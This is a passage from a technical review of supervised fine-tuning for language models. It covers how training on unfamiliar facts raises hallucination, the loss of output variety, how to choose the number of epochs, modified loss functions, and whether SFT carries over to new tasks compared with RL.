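- maybe known (23%), where it was sometimes right;
- weakly known (17%), where only random samples were ever right;
- unknown (36%), where the model never gave the right answer.

The model learned the unknown examples much more slowly than the known ones. Its accuracy on held-out questions peaked after 5 to 10 epochs, when it had learned most of the known examples and few of the unknown ones. Leaving out the unknown examples made little difference to accuracy at that point, but including them lowered it when the researchers continued training to 50 epochs and the model learned them all.

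| Training examples | Highly known test questions, at peak | After 50 epochs | All test questions, at peak | After 50 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known only | 98.7% | 98.4% | 40.5% | 40.0% |
| Maybe known only | 98.4% | 97.5% | 43.6% | 43.2% |
| Unknown only | 95.6% | 55.8% | 37.5% | 25.8% |

After training on unknown facts alone, the model got wrong nearly half of the questions that it had reliably answered before any fine-tuning. Gekhman and colleagues summarised the runs with mixed data in a formula:

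accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3K − 8.3U

K and U are the known and unknown examples that the model has learned, each as a share of the whole training set. If half the set is unknown, learning all of that half should lower accuracy by 8.3 × 0.5, or about 4.2 points. The measured accuracy of a model trained on such a set fell from a peak of 43.0% to 38.8% after 50 epochs, a drop of 4.2 points.

The harm spread to kinds of fact absent from the training data. For example, learning locations it hadn't known before could make the model worse at naming founders. The researchers took this as a sign that the model was learning to answer without a basis in its knowledge, as Schulman had predicted. However, they tested only one model, and only with short answers.

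### Habit or interference

Two years later, in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on Llama 3.1 8B and two sizes of Qwen 2.5. They trained each model on known and unknown facts and tested it on other facts it had known before training. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, reached 93% accuracy on the test facts, then lost about 15 points as it learned the unknown facts. When they trained it on known facts alone, it stayed near 96%. The larger models ended 11 to 12 points below where they would have been after training on known facts alone.

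The researchers then looked for the cause by inventing places and teaching the small model which country each was in. Some names combined pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others were random codes. The model knew nothing about either kind, so both should have reduced accuracy equally if it were learning a general habit of guessing. After a million invented facts, accuracy on real places had fallen by 39 points with the city-like names and by at most 4 with the codes. With 10,000 facts, the drop grew steadily from 2.1 to 10.3 points as the names became more like city names.

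Kaplan and colleagues explain this as interference between memories. In their simplified mathematical account, a model stores each fact under an internal representation of its subject. Teaching it that Bergadena is in Greece also pushes Milan towards Greece, in proportion to the overlap between the two representations:

change in Milan's score for Greece = learning rate × strength of the push towards Greece × overlap(Bergadena, Milan)

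Random codes overlap very little with Milan, so even a million of them do little damage. On this account, memorising an unfamiliar answer can do harm, though Goldberg had assumed it was harmless.

This is good evidence that guessing is not the whole explanation, but it doesn't rule guessing out, because a habit of guessing might also spread more easily between similar-looking names. Both sets of experiments also mainly counted errors on facts the model had once known, while Schulman was chiefly worried about questions it could never have answered. For such questions, *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites earlier work in which fine-tuned models imitated the answers attached to unfamiliar training examples. Interference may therefore explain much of why models lose old facts, and imitation may explain much of why they make up new ones.

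### Phrases borrowed from the training data

Ordinary instruction data mixes facts with style and advice. *A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning* (Ghosh, Evuru and colleagues, 2024) compares two ways of training Llama 2 models on several such datasets. Full fine-tuning adjusts all the model's weights, while LoRA uses fewer computing resources by freezing the original weights and training a small number of added ones. GPT-4 rated a model trained with LoRA on 1,000 examples as more factual and more helpful than one fully fine-tuned on 326,000. The LoRA model also did better on medical questions than a model fully fine-tuned on 52,000 medical examples.

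Four experts marked false or unhelpful phrases in the answers and searched the training data for their source. They traced 87% of 1,000 such phrases from fully fine-tuned models to examples about similar ideas, but only 13.9% of 500 phrases from LoRA models. One fully fine-tuned model claimed that the longest word in English was "Hooptown U.S.A." and the shortest was "atom". The experts linked the first to a training example about the world's largest basketball tournament and the second to one about folding paper on a molecular scale. These links depend on the experts' judgement, and Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that they are hard to establish.

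Long example answers added to the problem. The researchers had GPT-4 shorten the answers in LIMA's thousand examples, then compared a model trained on the short versions with one trained on the originals. In 32.5% of cases, only the model trained on the long answers invented facts to fill out its reply. In another 18%, only that model got the central facts wrong. In 11.5%, it gave the better answer, which was accurate and more detailed.

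LoRA may have looked safe mainly because models trained with it learned so little. Increasing the training data 326-fold barely changed their scores, and when Kaplan and colleagues used LoRA to teach new facts, it preserved old ones little better than full fine-tuning did. Ghosh and colleagues also limit their pessimistic conclusion to general-purpose instruction data, noting that datasets built for a particular skill, such as step-by-step mathematics, may give different results.

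### Matching the examples to the model

Developers can test the model on each example's content before training and remove the examples it never gets right. In experiments by Gekhman and colleagues, this barely lowered peak accuracy and prevented most of the later decline. Keeping only the facts the model knows best is a mistake, however, because training on maybe-known facts raised accuracy on other maybe-known facts to 69.9%, compared with 60.1% after training on highly known ones.

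Sorting each example took 170 short model answers, so a set of a thousand needs a manageable 170,000. Long answers are harder to sort because each contains many claims, and the researchers left that problem open. They report that Meta applied the same principle to Llama 3 by matching its instruction data to what the model had learned in pre-training.

Developers can change the answers in the unknown examples to "I don't know" instead of discarding the examples. Gekhman and colleagues did this with a training set in which half the examples were unknown. At its peak, the retrained model answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right, while the ordinary model answered everything and got 43.0% right. As a share of all questions, wrong answers fell from 57% to about 22%, but correct answers also fell, from 43% to about 36%. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much a wrong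 answer harms the user.

Schulman thought that SFT could show a model how to express doubt, but that teaching it when to do so would take RL. The experiment suggests that SFT can partly teach when as well, provided the labels match what this particular model knows. A different base model would therefore need new labels.

Another option is to have the model put the answers in its own words. Yu and colleagues describe methods that replace expert demonstrations with the model's own correct answers or, where it fails, with its rewriting of the reference answer. In *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Zhu, An and colleagues (2026) use a related method in which one copy of the model sees the reference answer in its prompt, and a second copy, which does not see it, learns to match the first copy's probabilities for each token. This lets other good wordings keep some of their probability.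 In tests on Qwen and Llama models, the method gave better accuracy on new tasks than SFT and generally did less damage to other abilities.

Rewriting alone does not remove unfamiliar facts. If "Solo" is in the prompt, the model can repeat it, and the rewritten answer will still train the model to state a fact it had not learned. For developers who need to add new facts, Kaplan and colleagues tried a penalty that keeps the model's probabilities close to those of an earlier copy. With the penalty, the small Qwen model learned the new facts almost as well and lost about 2 points on old ones instead of 15. On 15,000 examples from the Alpaca dataset, the penalty cut the loss of old facts from 7.4 points to 1.7, and an automatic judge rated the answers slightly higher than those from ordinary SFT.

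## Deciding how long to train and recognising overfitting

Training past the point where validation loss stops falling can still improve human ratings of a model's output, although the usual advice is to stop there to avoid overfitting. Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT's SFT models began to overfit after one epoch, judging by validation loss, but that more epochs raised both the labellers' ratings and the reward model's scores. They trained for 16 epochs and chose the final version by its reward-model score on the validation prompts.

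Zhou and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained LIMA. They tracked perplexity, which is the exponential of the average loss per token. A model always choosing between two equally likely tokens would have a perplexity of 2. On 2,000 held-out examples from Stack Exchange, perplexity rose during training even as ChatGPT rated the model's answers more highly. They trained for 15 epochs and picked a checkpoint, or saved copy of the model, from between the fifth and tenth epochs.

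### How the loss can rise while answers improve

Suppose a prompt has two equally good answers, and people write each half the time. A model that gives each answer a probability of 0.5 has an expected loss of 0.69 on a new demonstration. If further training moves the probabilities to 0.9 and 0.1, half of new demonstrations have a loss of 0.11 and the other half a loss of 2.30. The expected loss rises to 1.20, even though every answer the model writes is still good.

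The loss can also rise while the answers get better. Suppose a prompt has two good answers, which demonstrations use equally often. The model first gives each of them a probability of 0.4 and bad answers the remaining 0.2. After more training, the good answers have probabilities of 0.85 and 0.05, and the bad ones 0.1. The model now writes half as many bad answers, but its expected loss on a good demonstration has risen from 0.92 to 1.58.

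Training repeatedly on the same data tends to cause this kind of shift, because most prompts have a single example answer and each epoch raises the probability of that wording. The validation loss depends heavily on the wordings that have become rare, but a user normally reads only one answer and doesn't see how unlikely the others were.

The higher loss still reflects a real change, because the model's answers have become less varied and its probabilities are less well calibrated, meaning they no longer match how often things happen. In the first example, the model gives 0.9 to an answer that people write only half the time. This hardly matters for a choice of wording, but it matters more if the model gives 0.9 to a diagnosis that is right half the time, because a doctor can then no longer use the model's confidence to decide when to check. A rising validation loss does not by itself show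 whether the cause is lost variety, poor calibration or worse answers.

### Measuring the loss of variety

Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026), in *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, measured how varied six models' answers were before and after SFT on the Alpaca dataset. They used two sets of prompts, one asking for story continuations and the other giving short instructions. They collected several answers to each prompt and computed Self-BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how many words and phrases the answers share, so a higher score means less variety.

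| Model | Stories, before | Stories, after | Instructions, before | Instructions, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 12B | 11.4 | 22.5 | 12.7 | 44.5 |
| OLMo-2 13B | 12.3 | 24.5 | 13.9 | 45.0 |
| Pythia 12B | 9.3 | 23.8 | 8.4 | 35.9 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 11.5 | 22.6 | 12.2 | 44.5 |
| Qwen-3 8B | 24.9 | 22.3 | 31.5 | 44.9 |
| Phi-4 14B | 13.8 | 24.8 | 17.6 | 46.6 |

Overlap roughly doubled on stories for most models and rose even more on instructions. Qwen-3 was the exception on stories, which the researchers attribute to its earlier training. It kept trying to reason step by step even when asked to continue a story.

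Some of the lost variety was not worth keeping. Incoherent answers also differ from one another, so a model that stops producing them will look less varied. An automatic judge rated the base models' stories between 2.9 and 3.9 out of 5, and the stories after SFT between 3.7 and 4.8.

Incoherence does not explain all of the lost variety, however. Klypa and Cherednichenko also trained the models with their own loss function, TOFU. With it, OLMo-2's stories had an overlap of 11.9, about the same as before fine-tuning, and a quality of 4.6, close to the 4.8 from ordinary SFT. On instructions, TOFU gave an overlap of 21.3, less than half that of ordinary SFT. TOFU's answers were also the most varied in a separate test that measured differences in meaning instead of wording.

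TOFU combines two earlier ideas. The first, GEM, limits how confident the model becomes. Before computing the loss, it sharpens the model's probabilities, making the most likely token even more likely. Suppose the token in the training example has a probability of 0.75 and the only alternative has 0.25. If GEM squares both and rescales them to add up to 1, they become 0.9 and 0.1. In ordinary SFT, the upward push on the training token's score would be 1 − 0.75 = 0.25. With GEM it is 1 − 0.9 = 0.1, so the alternative keeps more of its probability.

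The other idea, focal loss, comes from computer vision and gives more weight to examples that the model has not yet learned well:

focal loss = −(1 − p)^γ log p

Here p is the probability of the example's token, and a larger γ gives less weight to tokens that the model already predicts confidently. Focal loss alone also preserved some variety, which supports the researchers' view that ordinary SFT neglects rare patterns in the training data. A related loss from 2025, λ-PR, stops training on tokens once the model predicts them well. It produced the most varied answers, but Klypa and Cherednichenko considered them too poor to use.

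Protecting variety during SFT helps if someone can later check many answers automatically, but it can hurt a user who reads only the first. On Minerva, a set of hard maths and science problems, Qwen-2.5-Math 7B solved 38.6% of problems in at least one of several attempts after TOFU, compared with 30.9% after ordinary SFT. Its average success per attempt hardly changed (14.7% against 15.1%). On the easier GSM8K problems, TOFU raised the share solved at least once from 81.7% to 88.0%, but lowered average success per attempt from 60.1% to 46.8%.

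Many attempts are useful mainly in RL, because RL can only strengthen answers that the model sometimes produces. *SED-SFT* (Chen, Liu and Meng, 2026) used a loss that encourages variety only where several next tokens are plausible. Compared with ordinary SFT, this modestly improved maths scores after the later RL stage, by 2.06 points for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and 1.20 points for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model.

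### Longer training on reasoning examples

Long chains of thought are harder to learn than short answers, and stopping early can give a misleading picture of what SFT does. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned base models on 20,480 maths problems with long worked solutions. The solutions came from Qwen3-32B, a larger model, and the researchers kept only those with correct final answers. They trained for eight epochs with 256 examples per update, for a total of 640 updates. They tested the models on maths, coding, science, instruction following and safety.

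After one epoch, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model was much better at maths, only a little better at coding and science, and worse at following instructions. Earlier studies had stopped at about this point and concluded that SFT does not carry over to other tasks. As training continued, performance on several of the other tasks fell, then recovered and passed the base model's level. Coding accuracy rose from 37.5% before training to 55.1% after eight epochs, and instruction following rose from 64.2% to 68.9%.

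The model's answers also became much longer early on, when it often explored unproductive paths again and again, and then shortened as accuracy recovered. This suggests that the model learns to produce text that looks like long reasoning before it learns to reason well at length. Recovery is not guaranteed, since it also depended on good data and a capable enough base model.

#### The same number of updates

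The improvement might have come from repetition or from more updates. To separate the two, Ren and colleagues trained the 14-billion-parameter model for 640 updates in three ways.

| Test | 20,000 examples once, 32 per update | 2,500 examples eight times, 32 per update | 20,000 examples eight times, 256 per update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition maths (AIME24) | 48.0% | 61.7% | 66.0% |
| Coding (LiveCodeBench) | 45.4% | 51.7% | 55.1% |
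| Science (GPQA-Diamond) | 46.8% | 59.9% | 63.3% |
| Instruction following (IFEval) | 59.8% | 63.4% | 68.9% |
| Truthfulness (HaluEval) | 75.2% | 72.6% | 72.8% |

Training repeatedly on the small set beat a single pass through the large one on eight of the nine tests, all except HaluEval. AIME24 has only 30 problems, so the gap there is about four problems, but chance is unlikely to explain an advantage across eight tests.

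The researchers conclude from the last column that more varied data still helps, but this comparison is less well controlled. With 256 examples in each update, the model processed eight times as many examples in total as in the other two runs, so the benefit may have come from variety, extra computation or both.

#### How far repetition can go

Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues took repetition much further in *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026). They gave every run 51,200 updates of one example each, so more epochs meant fewer different examples. The table shows average accuracy on two years of AIME problems and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

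| Epochs | Different examples | Olmo3-7B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51,200 | 17.2% | 15.0% | 8.4% |
| 8 | 6,400 | 36.5% | 33.4% | 29.1% |
| 16 | 3,200 | 38.5% | 37.6% | 25.7% |
| 32 | 1,600 | 38.8% | 36.2% | 22.9% |
| 128 | 400 | 38.4% | 30.4% | 12.4% |

Training Olmo3-7B on 400 examples for 128 epochs gave more than twice the accuracy of training it on 51,200 examples once, even though the researchers had chosen the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment, to suit the single-pass run. Validation loss rose substantially as the number of epochs increased, and the model became more confident in predictions that did not match the held-out examples. A developer who stopped at the lowest validation loss would have missed most of the improvement.

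Part of the gain came from the model learning to finish its answers. After one epoch, Olmo3-7B finished within the 30,000-token limit in only 24% of attempts, compared with 89% after 32 epochs. An unfinished answer scores nothing, so the model trained for one epoch may have been better at reasoning than its accuracy suggests.

The training solutions did not always have to be correct. In a separate experiment, Olmo3-7B scored 40.0% on AIME 2024 after training for 16 epochs on solutions with wrong final answers, slightly above the 37.3% it scored after training on correct ones. Kopiczko and colleagues suggest that the wrong solutions may have come from harder problems. They also think repetition may bring out reasoning the base model could already do, but they regard the cause as an open question.

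These results do not support repeating examples indefinitely. Qwen3-4B was most accurate at eight epochs and less than half as accurate at 128. The table cannot show how much of the drop repetition caused, because the 128-epoch run also used one-sixteenth as many different examples as the eight-epoch run.

The number of epochs used in current practice varies widely. Kopiczko and colleagues list two for Olmo 3, which used more than two million examples; two or three for DeepSeek-R1; and 15 for LIMO, which used a small, carefully selected set of reasoning examples.

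### When training really does go too far

Ren and colleagues also tried to cause overfitting. Their normal schedule lowered the learning rate gradually. When they doubled training to 16 epochs with this schedule, performance on most tests held steady or kept improving. When they kept the learning rate constant for 16 epochs, performance on some tests outside maths got worse towards the end. When they also doubled the learning rate, performance fell on maths and most of the other tasks.

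In this last run, answers began to grow longer again. Longer answers can therefore appear both early and late in training, and accuracy on the trained task helps to tell the two cases apart. Maths accuracy was improving or soon recovered in the normal run while other tasks dipped, but it fell along with them in the overfitted run.

Developers may be able to repeat ordinary instruction data fewer times. In *Ambient LLMs*, Daras, Papachristou and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 215,000 examples from a broad mix of requests. Going from two epochs to six raised instruction following from 71.0% to 80.8% but lowered every other score. For example, competition-style maths fell from 37.3% to 30.0% and coding from 81.3% to 75.5%. The model was still learning what most of the data taught, so a developer who measured only instruction following would have missed the decline. In experiments by Gekhman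 and colleagues, training on unfamiliar facts also did most of its damage late, so the number of safe epochs depends partly on the content of the examples.

### Changing the loss

Stopping earlier reduces the damage but also limits what the model learns. Many researchers have therefore tried to change the loss so that longer training does less harm. Yu and colleagues sort these methods by whether they reweight individual tokens, reweight whole examples or restrict how much the model's probabilities can change.

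#### Dynamic fine-tuning

Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, argue that the 1/p reward in the RL version of SFT is a flaw. It becomes very large for unlikely answers, which makes training unstable and ties the model too closely to rare wordings. Their method, dynamic fine-tuning (DFT), cancels it by multiplying each token's loss by the token's current probability:

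DFT loss = −Σₜ [pₜ] log pₜ

The brackets mean that training treats the weight as a fixed number, so the model cannot lower the loss by lowering the weight. The table shows the effect as the upward push on each token's score, using the three token probabilities from the first worked example.

| Probability of the example's token | Ordinary SFT | DFT | Focal loss, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.02 |
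| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 1.10 |

Wu and colleagues point out that DFT does the opposite of focal loss, which gives more weight to tokens that the model predicts badly. DFT gives those tokens little weight, on the view that memorising is now a bigger problem for large models than learning too little.

The reported gains from DFT are large. After training on 100,000 maths problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average score on five maths tests rose from 21.3% to 37.2% with DFT, but only to 23.6% with ordinary SFT. Llama-3.1-8B's average rose from 1.0% to 11.0% with DFT and to 6.3% with ordinary SFT. On AIME24, the Qwen model scored 6.7% before training, 2.5% after ordinary SFT and 8.6% after DFT.

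Some of this advantage may come from the data, since Ren and colleagues note that DFT's training solutions varied in quality. When demonstrations skip steps or contain mistakes, ignoring surprising tokens is a rough way of ignoring bad ones. DFT might therefore help less with demonstrations that someone has already checked.

DFT can also reduce the variety of a model's outputs, because a token that gains probability gains weight, which raises its probability further. *PriFT* (2026) found that after DFT, Qwen2.5-Math-7B assigned probabilities close to 1 to a large share of its tokens. The model solved many problems within a few attempts, but further attempts solved fewer additional problems than with other methods. *PriFT* instead takes each token's weight from a fixed copy of the base model, so the weights cannot reinforce themselves. This preserved more variety.

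*What Should SFT Learn?* (Gu, Niu and colleagues, 2026) raises a more basic objection to both methods. An unlikely token may be a mistake, but it may also be what the demonstration is meant to teach. If a model always uses algebra for a certain kind of problem and a demonstration uses a diagram, the words that introduce the diagram will be improbable, and DFT would give them little weight.

Gu and colleagues' method compares the base model's probability for each token with and without the prompt. If the prompt makes a token much more likely, the token is probably related to the task, and the method gives it more weight. They report better results on maths and coding than with ordinary SFT or earlier reweighting methods. But the method gives no weight to tokens that the prompt does not make more likely, so behaviour that is entirely new to the base model remains hard to teach this way.

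#### Staying close to the base model

Another approach adds a penalty for moving away from the base model:

loss = −log p(y) + λ × KL(base, tuned)

Here y is the example's token and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is zero when training starts and grows as the two models' probabilities move apart. A method called ASFT combines this penalty with DFT's weights. Yu and colleagues also describe versions that block updates beyond a set distance, or that update the reference model during training.

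A plain penalty preserves the base model's unwanted behaviour as well as its useful behaviour. If the base model tends to respond to a request with another request, the penalty also slows the correction of that tendency.

Ambient SFT, which Daras and colleagues published in November 2026, tries to keep the base model's broad knowledge without holding on to its exact preferences. It applies the penalty only after flattening both models' probabilities:

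loss = −log p(y) + λ × KL(base at temperature T, tuned at temperature T)

Applying a temperature T means raising every probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to add up to 1. With T = 2.5, the researchers' usual setting, a token that was 900 times less likely than another becomes only about 15 times less likely. Rare tokens therefore count for more in the comparison, and disagreements about the leading tokens add less to the penalty. Suppose the base model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the tuned model gives them 0.5 each. The KL divergence is 0.37 without the temperature and 0.09 with T = 2.5. As T grows, the penalty shrinks towards zero, leaving ordinary SFT.

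Daras and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3 base models on about 21,000 general examples and gave them eight tests.

| Model size | Maths (MATH): base, SFT, Ambient | Instruction following: base, SFT, Ambient | Ambient's average gain over SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 33.8, 24.3, 40.4 | 37.9, 58.8, 52.3 | 20.3% |
| 4B | 43.5, 36.4, 42.2 | 45.5, 76.3, 71.0 | 8.0% |
| 8B | 48.5, 38.7, 53.5 | 56.2, 77.1, 71.7 | 10.2% |
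| 14B | 51.2, 42.8, 58.9 | 68.0, 78.6, 78.6 | 8.7% |

The average gains are relative, and the base models without fine-tuning also beat ordinary SFT on this average, by 5.7% to 9.1%, because SFT had made them worse at most of the tests. Much of Ambient SFT's gain therefore comes from avoiding that damage. Models trained with Ambient SFT followed instructions less well than those trained with ordinary SFT, except for the largest model. Setting a separate temperature for each data source nearly closed that gap in the smallest model and closed it in the 4B and 8B models.

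Flattening accounts for a small part of the benefit on general data. For the 1.7B model, a plain penalty without flattening gave a gain of 17.0%, and a penalty on changes to the model's weights gave 15.3%. Flattening mattered more on long reasoning examples, because a model that has to learn a very different way of answering needs freedom to change. On those examples, Ambient SFT beat ordinary SFT by 3.5%, but the plain penalty did 7.3% worse than ordinary SFT, and the penalty on weights left the model about where it had started.

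Ambient SFT also made longer training safer. Between two and six epochs, instruction following rose from 63.8% to 73.4%, while the other scores changed by about two points at most. The final score was slightly above the 71.0% that ordinary SFT reached after two epochs, but below the 80.8% it reached after six. Training with Ambient SFT takes about 10% longer because the base model also has to process some of the data.

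### Choosing when to stop

Validation loss is a reasonable guide when the aim is to predict a body of text, and Daras and colleagues used it this way when they adapted a model to news articles and computer code. It can also reveal faults such as a mistake in the data format. When training an assistant, a rising validation loss is a reason to check the model's answers, but it is not enough reason to stop training.

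The most direct check is to generate answers at several points in training and judge them. Automatic marking works for maths and code. Open-ended answers need people or a reward model to judge them, and both can favour style over substance, as the judge did in the experiments by Raghavendra and colleagues. A developer who uses a reward model's score to select a checkpoint should not also use that score to show how good the checkpoint is.

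A small difference between checkpoints on a small test set is weak evidence that one is better. If a model succeeds on about half of 50 prompts, the standard error of its success rate is roughly seven percentage points. If ten checkpoints are compared this way, the top one's lead is probably due in part to luck, so the final measurement needs prompts that weren't used to choose the checkpoint.

Generating several answers to each prompt takes more compute but shows whether the answers are becoming copies of one another. For reasoning models, the developer can also record the length of the answers and the share that finish. Kopiczko and colleagues recommend tracking training token accuracy, the share of tokens in the training answers that the model ranks as most likely. In their experiments, improvement levelled off as token accuracy approached 100%. Qwen3-4B did best at 96% and then declined,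 so high token accuracy is better used as a signal to start comparing checkpoints closely than as a target.

An early checkpoint from a long run also differs from the final model of a short run. Most schedules lower the learning rate towards the end, and a checkpoint from the second of eight epochs is saved before that happens. Kopiczko and colleagues avoided this problem by training every combination of epochs and examples separately from the base model. A developer without enough compute for that can still complete runs at the two or three most promising lengths before choosing between them.

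## Testing whether training carries over to new tasks

A fine-tuned model can score well on held-out prompts and still fail when the task changes a little. Researchers measure how far training carries over by training a model on one task and testing it on another that differs in a known way.

### Building the test

The test task may differ only slightly from the training task. A researcher might teach a model a card game in which kings count as 10, then state in the prompt that kings now count as 13. The rules can also stay the same while the cards change colour or the puzzle gets bigger. A larger change is to train on maths and test on coding or science. Changing a rule mainly tests whether the model still follows its instructions, while changing the field tests whether it has learned methods that are useful in other fields, so a model may pass one kind of test and fail the other.

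A score on the new task means little without the model's score before training. If a model answers 40% of science questions correctly after training on maths, the training may have helped, hurt or made no difference. Researchers often also compare the model with a copy trained on the same task through RL. If neither copy improves on the new task, the training task may be too narrow to teach anything general. If only the SFT copy fails to improve, the cause may be SFT itself or the demonstrations used, and much of the dispute is about which of the two is responsible.

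### Card games and street directions

The best-known tests of this kind are in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025). In its card game, the model has to combine the values of four playing cards to make 24, using each card once. During training, jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10. In the test, they counted as 11, 12 and 13, which was stated in the prompt. For example, an ace, a 3, a 6 and a king can be solved under the training rule with 10 × 3 − 6 × 1 = 24. Under the new rule the same formula gives 33, so the model needs a different one, such as (13 − 1) × 6 ÷ 3.

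In the other task, the model followed written directions through city streets. It learned to turn by compass direction ("north", "southwest") and then had to use "left", "right", "slightly left" and "slightly right". Both tasks had a text version and a version in which the model had to recognise cards or landmarks in images. For the image versions, the researchers also kept the rules fixed but changed the images, switching from black cards to red ones or from New York to cities around the world.

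They started with Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, an open model from Meta, and gave it some SFT. They then trained one copy with more SFT and another with RL, using the same amount of computation for each. The table shows how both copies performed after each kind of change.

| Test | Shared starting point | More SFT | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| New card values, text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| New card values, images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
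| New direction words, text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| New direction words, images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |
| New card colour | 23.6% | 13.7% | 41.2% |
| New cities | 16.7% | 11.1% | 77.8% |

The rows for new direction words give the share of individual steps that were correct, and the others give the share of hands or routes completed. SFT lowered every score and RL raised every score, but by widely varying amounts. With new card values, RL raised the score by only about three points, and the model still failed on 85% of hands. The test in new cities had 18 routes, so the changes there amount to one fewer route completed after SFT and eleven more after RL.

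Accuracy fell to 1.3%, far below the 17% or so expected from guessing at random among the six permitted actions (four turns, moving forward and stopping). The model was probably not choosing among those actions.

SFT also did poorly on the image version of the card game under the original rule. Ten further runs with different settings never scored much above 30%, and the model became worse at recognising the cards. Chu and colleagues suspect that the model fitted the many reasoning tokens in each answer but fitted the few that named the cards poorly. The SFT loss gives those few tokens no extra weight, even though the rest of the answer depends on them.

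#### What RL needed

RL also worked only under certain conditions. When Chu and colleagues applied RL to the model without any SFT, every run failed, because the model wrote long, rambling answers and the program could not find anything in them to reward. RL also did not restore the performance of a copy that had received far too much SFT. Performance under the new card values improved by 0.48 points when the model had one attempt per hand during RL, and by 5.99 points when it had ten attempts with feedback after each. Part of RL's advantage therefore came from practice at revising answers, while the SFT demonstrations showed only a single correct answer.

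The researchers tried to remove this difference by running SFT on sequences that included mistakes and feedback. Performance under the new rule still fell, and they concluded that SFT memorises regardless of the data. But these sequences contained different attempts under the same rule.

SFT may contribute little more than a format before RL. Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*, trained a model with 1 billion parameters on GSM8K maths problems and counted a problem as solved if either of two attempts was right. The model solved 35.0% of problems after RL alone and 60.7% after SFT on correct solutions followed by RL. When the researchers replaced those solutions with eight three-line examples of false addition, such as 655 + 115 = 26, the model solved 69.3% after RL. The tests used the same kind of problem as the training, so they don't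 measure transfer, but they show that a model can learn the layout of an answer from SFT and the reasoning during RL.

### Errors that lead to more errors

SFT's weakness is often explained by compounding errors, an idea older than language models. Because SFT never trains on the model's own answers, a mistake may leave the model in a situation that no example showed, where it is more likely to make another. For example, if every demonstration of a maths problem continues from a correct subtotal, the model never learns what to do after writing a wrong one. Jiang and colleagues include compounding errors among the weaknesses SFT shares with other forms of behaviour cloning.

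In 2010, Ross and Bagnell gave the problem a mathematical form. Suppose a task has T steps, and the model makes a mistake with probability e at each step while it is still on the expert's path. By step t, the chance that it has left the path is at most e × t. In the worst case it never finds its way back, and every later step is also a mistake. Adding up the steps gives:

expected mistakes ≤ e × (1 + 2 + … + T) ≈ eT²/2

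Researchers usually drop the constant and say that the bound on the expected number of mistakes grows as eT², where e is the error rate and T is the number of steps. If one mistake did not make others more likely, the expected number would be only eT. When e is 0.001 and T is 100, eT² is 10 mistakes and eT is 0.1. Doubling the number of steps doubles eT but quadruples eT².

In many tasks, mistakes do less harm than in this worst case. The model may be able to recover from a mistake, for example by correcting an earlier line in its chain of thought. One remedy, DAgger, is to let the model act and have the expert show what to do in each situation the model reaches. With DAgger, errors grow roughly in proportion to T when a single mistake does little harm. RL also trains the model in situations that its own actions have led to, which is one reason to expect RL to produce more robust behaviour.

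#### When copying avoids the problem

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) showed that copying can avoid this growth if it uses the logarithmic loss, as SFT does. The older argument treats the error rate per step as fixed. But a language model uses the same parameters at every step, so a demonstration with 100 steps provides 100 training examples for those parameters, and the error rate per step can fall as demonstrations get longer.

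Their proof looks at whole answers. Let q be the probability that the model departs from the expert anywhere in an answer. Until the first departure, the two follow the same path, so q is the same whether the expert or the model is in charge. This is important because training measures the model only on the expert's path. A departure can cost at most R, the largest total reward an answer can earn, so the model's average shortfall is at most q × R. With n demonstrations, the full bound is:

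shortfall ≤ 8R × log(2N/δ) / n

N is the number of ways of behaving the model could learn, and δ is the probability that the bound fails. The bound depends on the length of the task only if length affects N or R. If the only reward is one point for a correct final answer, R is 1 and length makes no difference. If every step earns a point, R equals the number of steps, T, and the bound grows in proportion to length.

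In the earlier example, with 100 steps and an error rate of 0.001 per step, q is about 0.1 and the bound is about 10 mistakes. If the task doubles to 200 steps and q stays at 0.1, the bound rises to 20. If that error rate stays fixed instead, the eT² bound rises to 40.

The result assumes that the model can behave exactly like the expert and that the expert always makes the same choice in the same situation. Human labellers break the second assumption, since two people rarely write the same answer. When the expert's choices vary, the shortfall generally shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of demonstrations, so halving it takes four times as many demonstrations instead of twice as many. If the model cannot behave exactly like the expert, such as when a small model copies a much stronger one, length may matter again.

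Foster and colleagues tested the theory on a simulated walking figure and an Atari game, and found that longer episodes did not noticeably increase the shortfall. Results were less clear on a task of closing brackets in the right order, where longer sequences also require a more capable expert.

Compounding errors can explain little of the failure in the card game, because an answer is one short formula. The reply by Foster and colleagues does not predict success there either, because their guarantee covers the task that the expert demonstrated, not a new version with different rules.

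### A rule that never changed in training

Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) give a more direct explanation in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*. They repeated the card game with 10,000 of the original demonstrations and added Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. The models learned to move with the words "up", "down", "left" and "right". The test prompt renamed these moves, for example using 1 for up and 2 for down.

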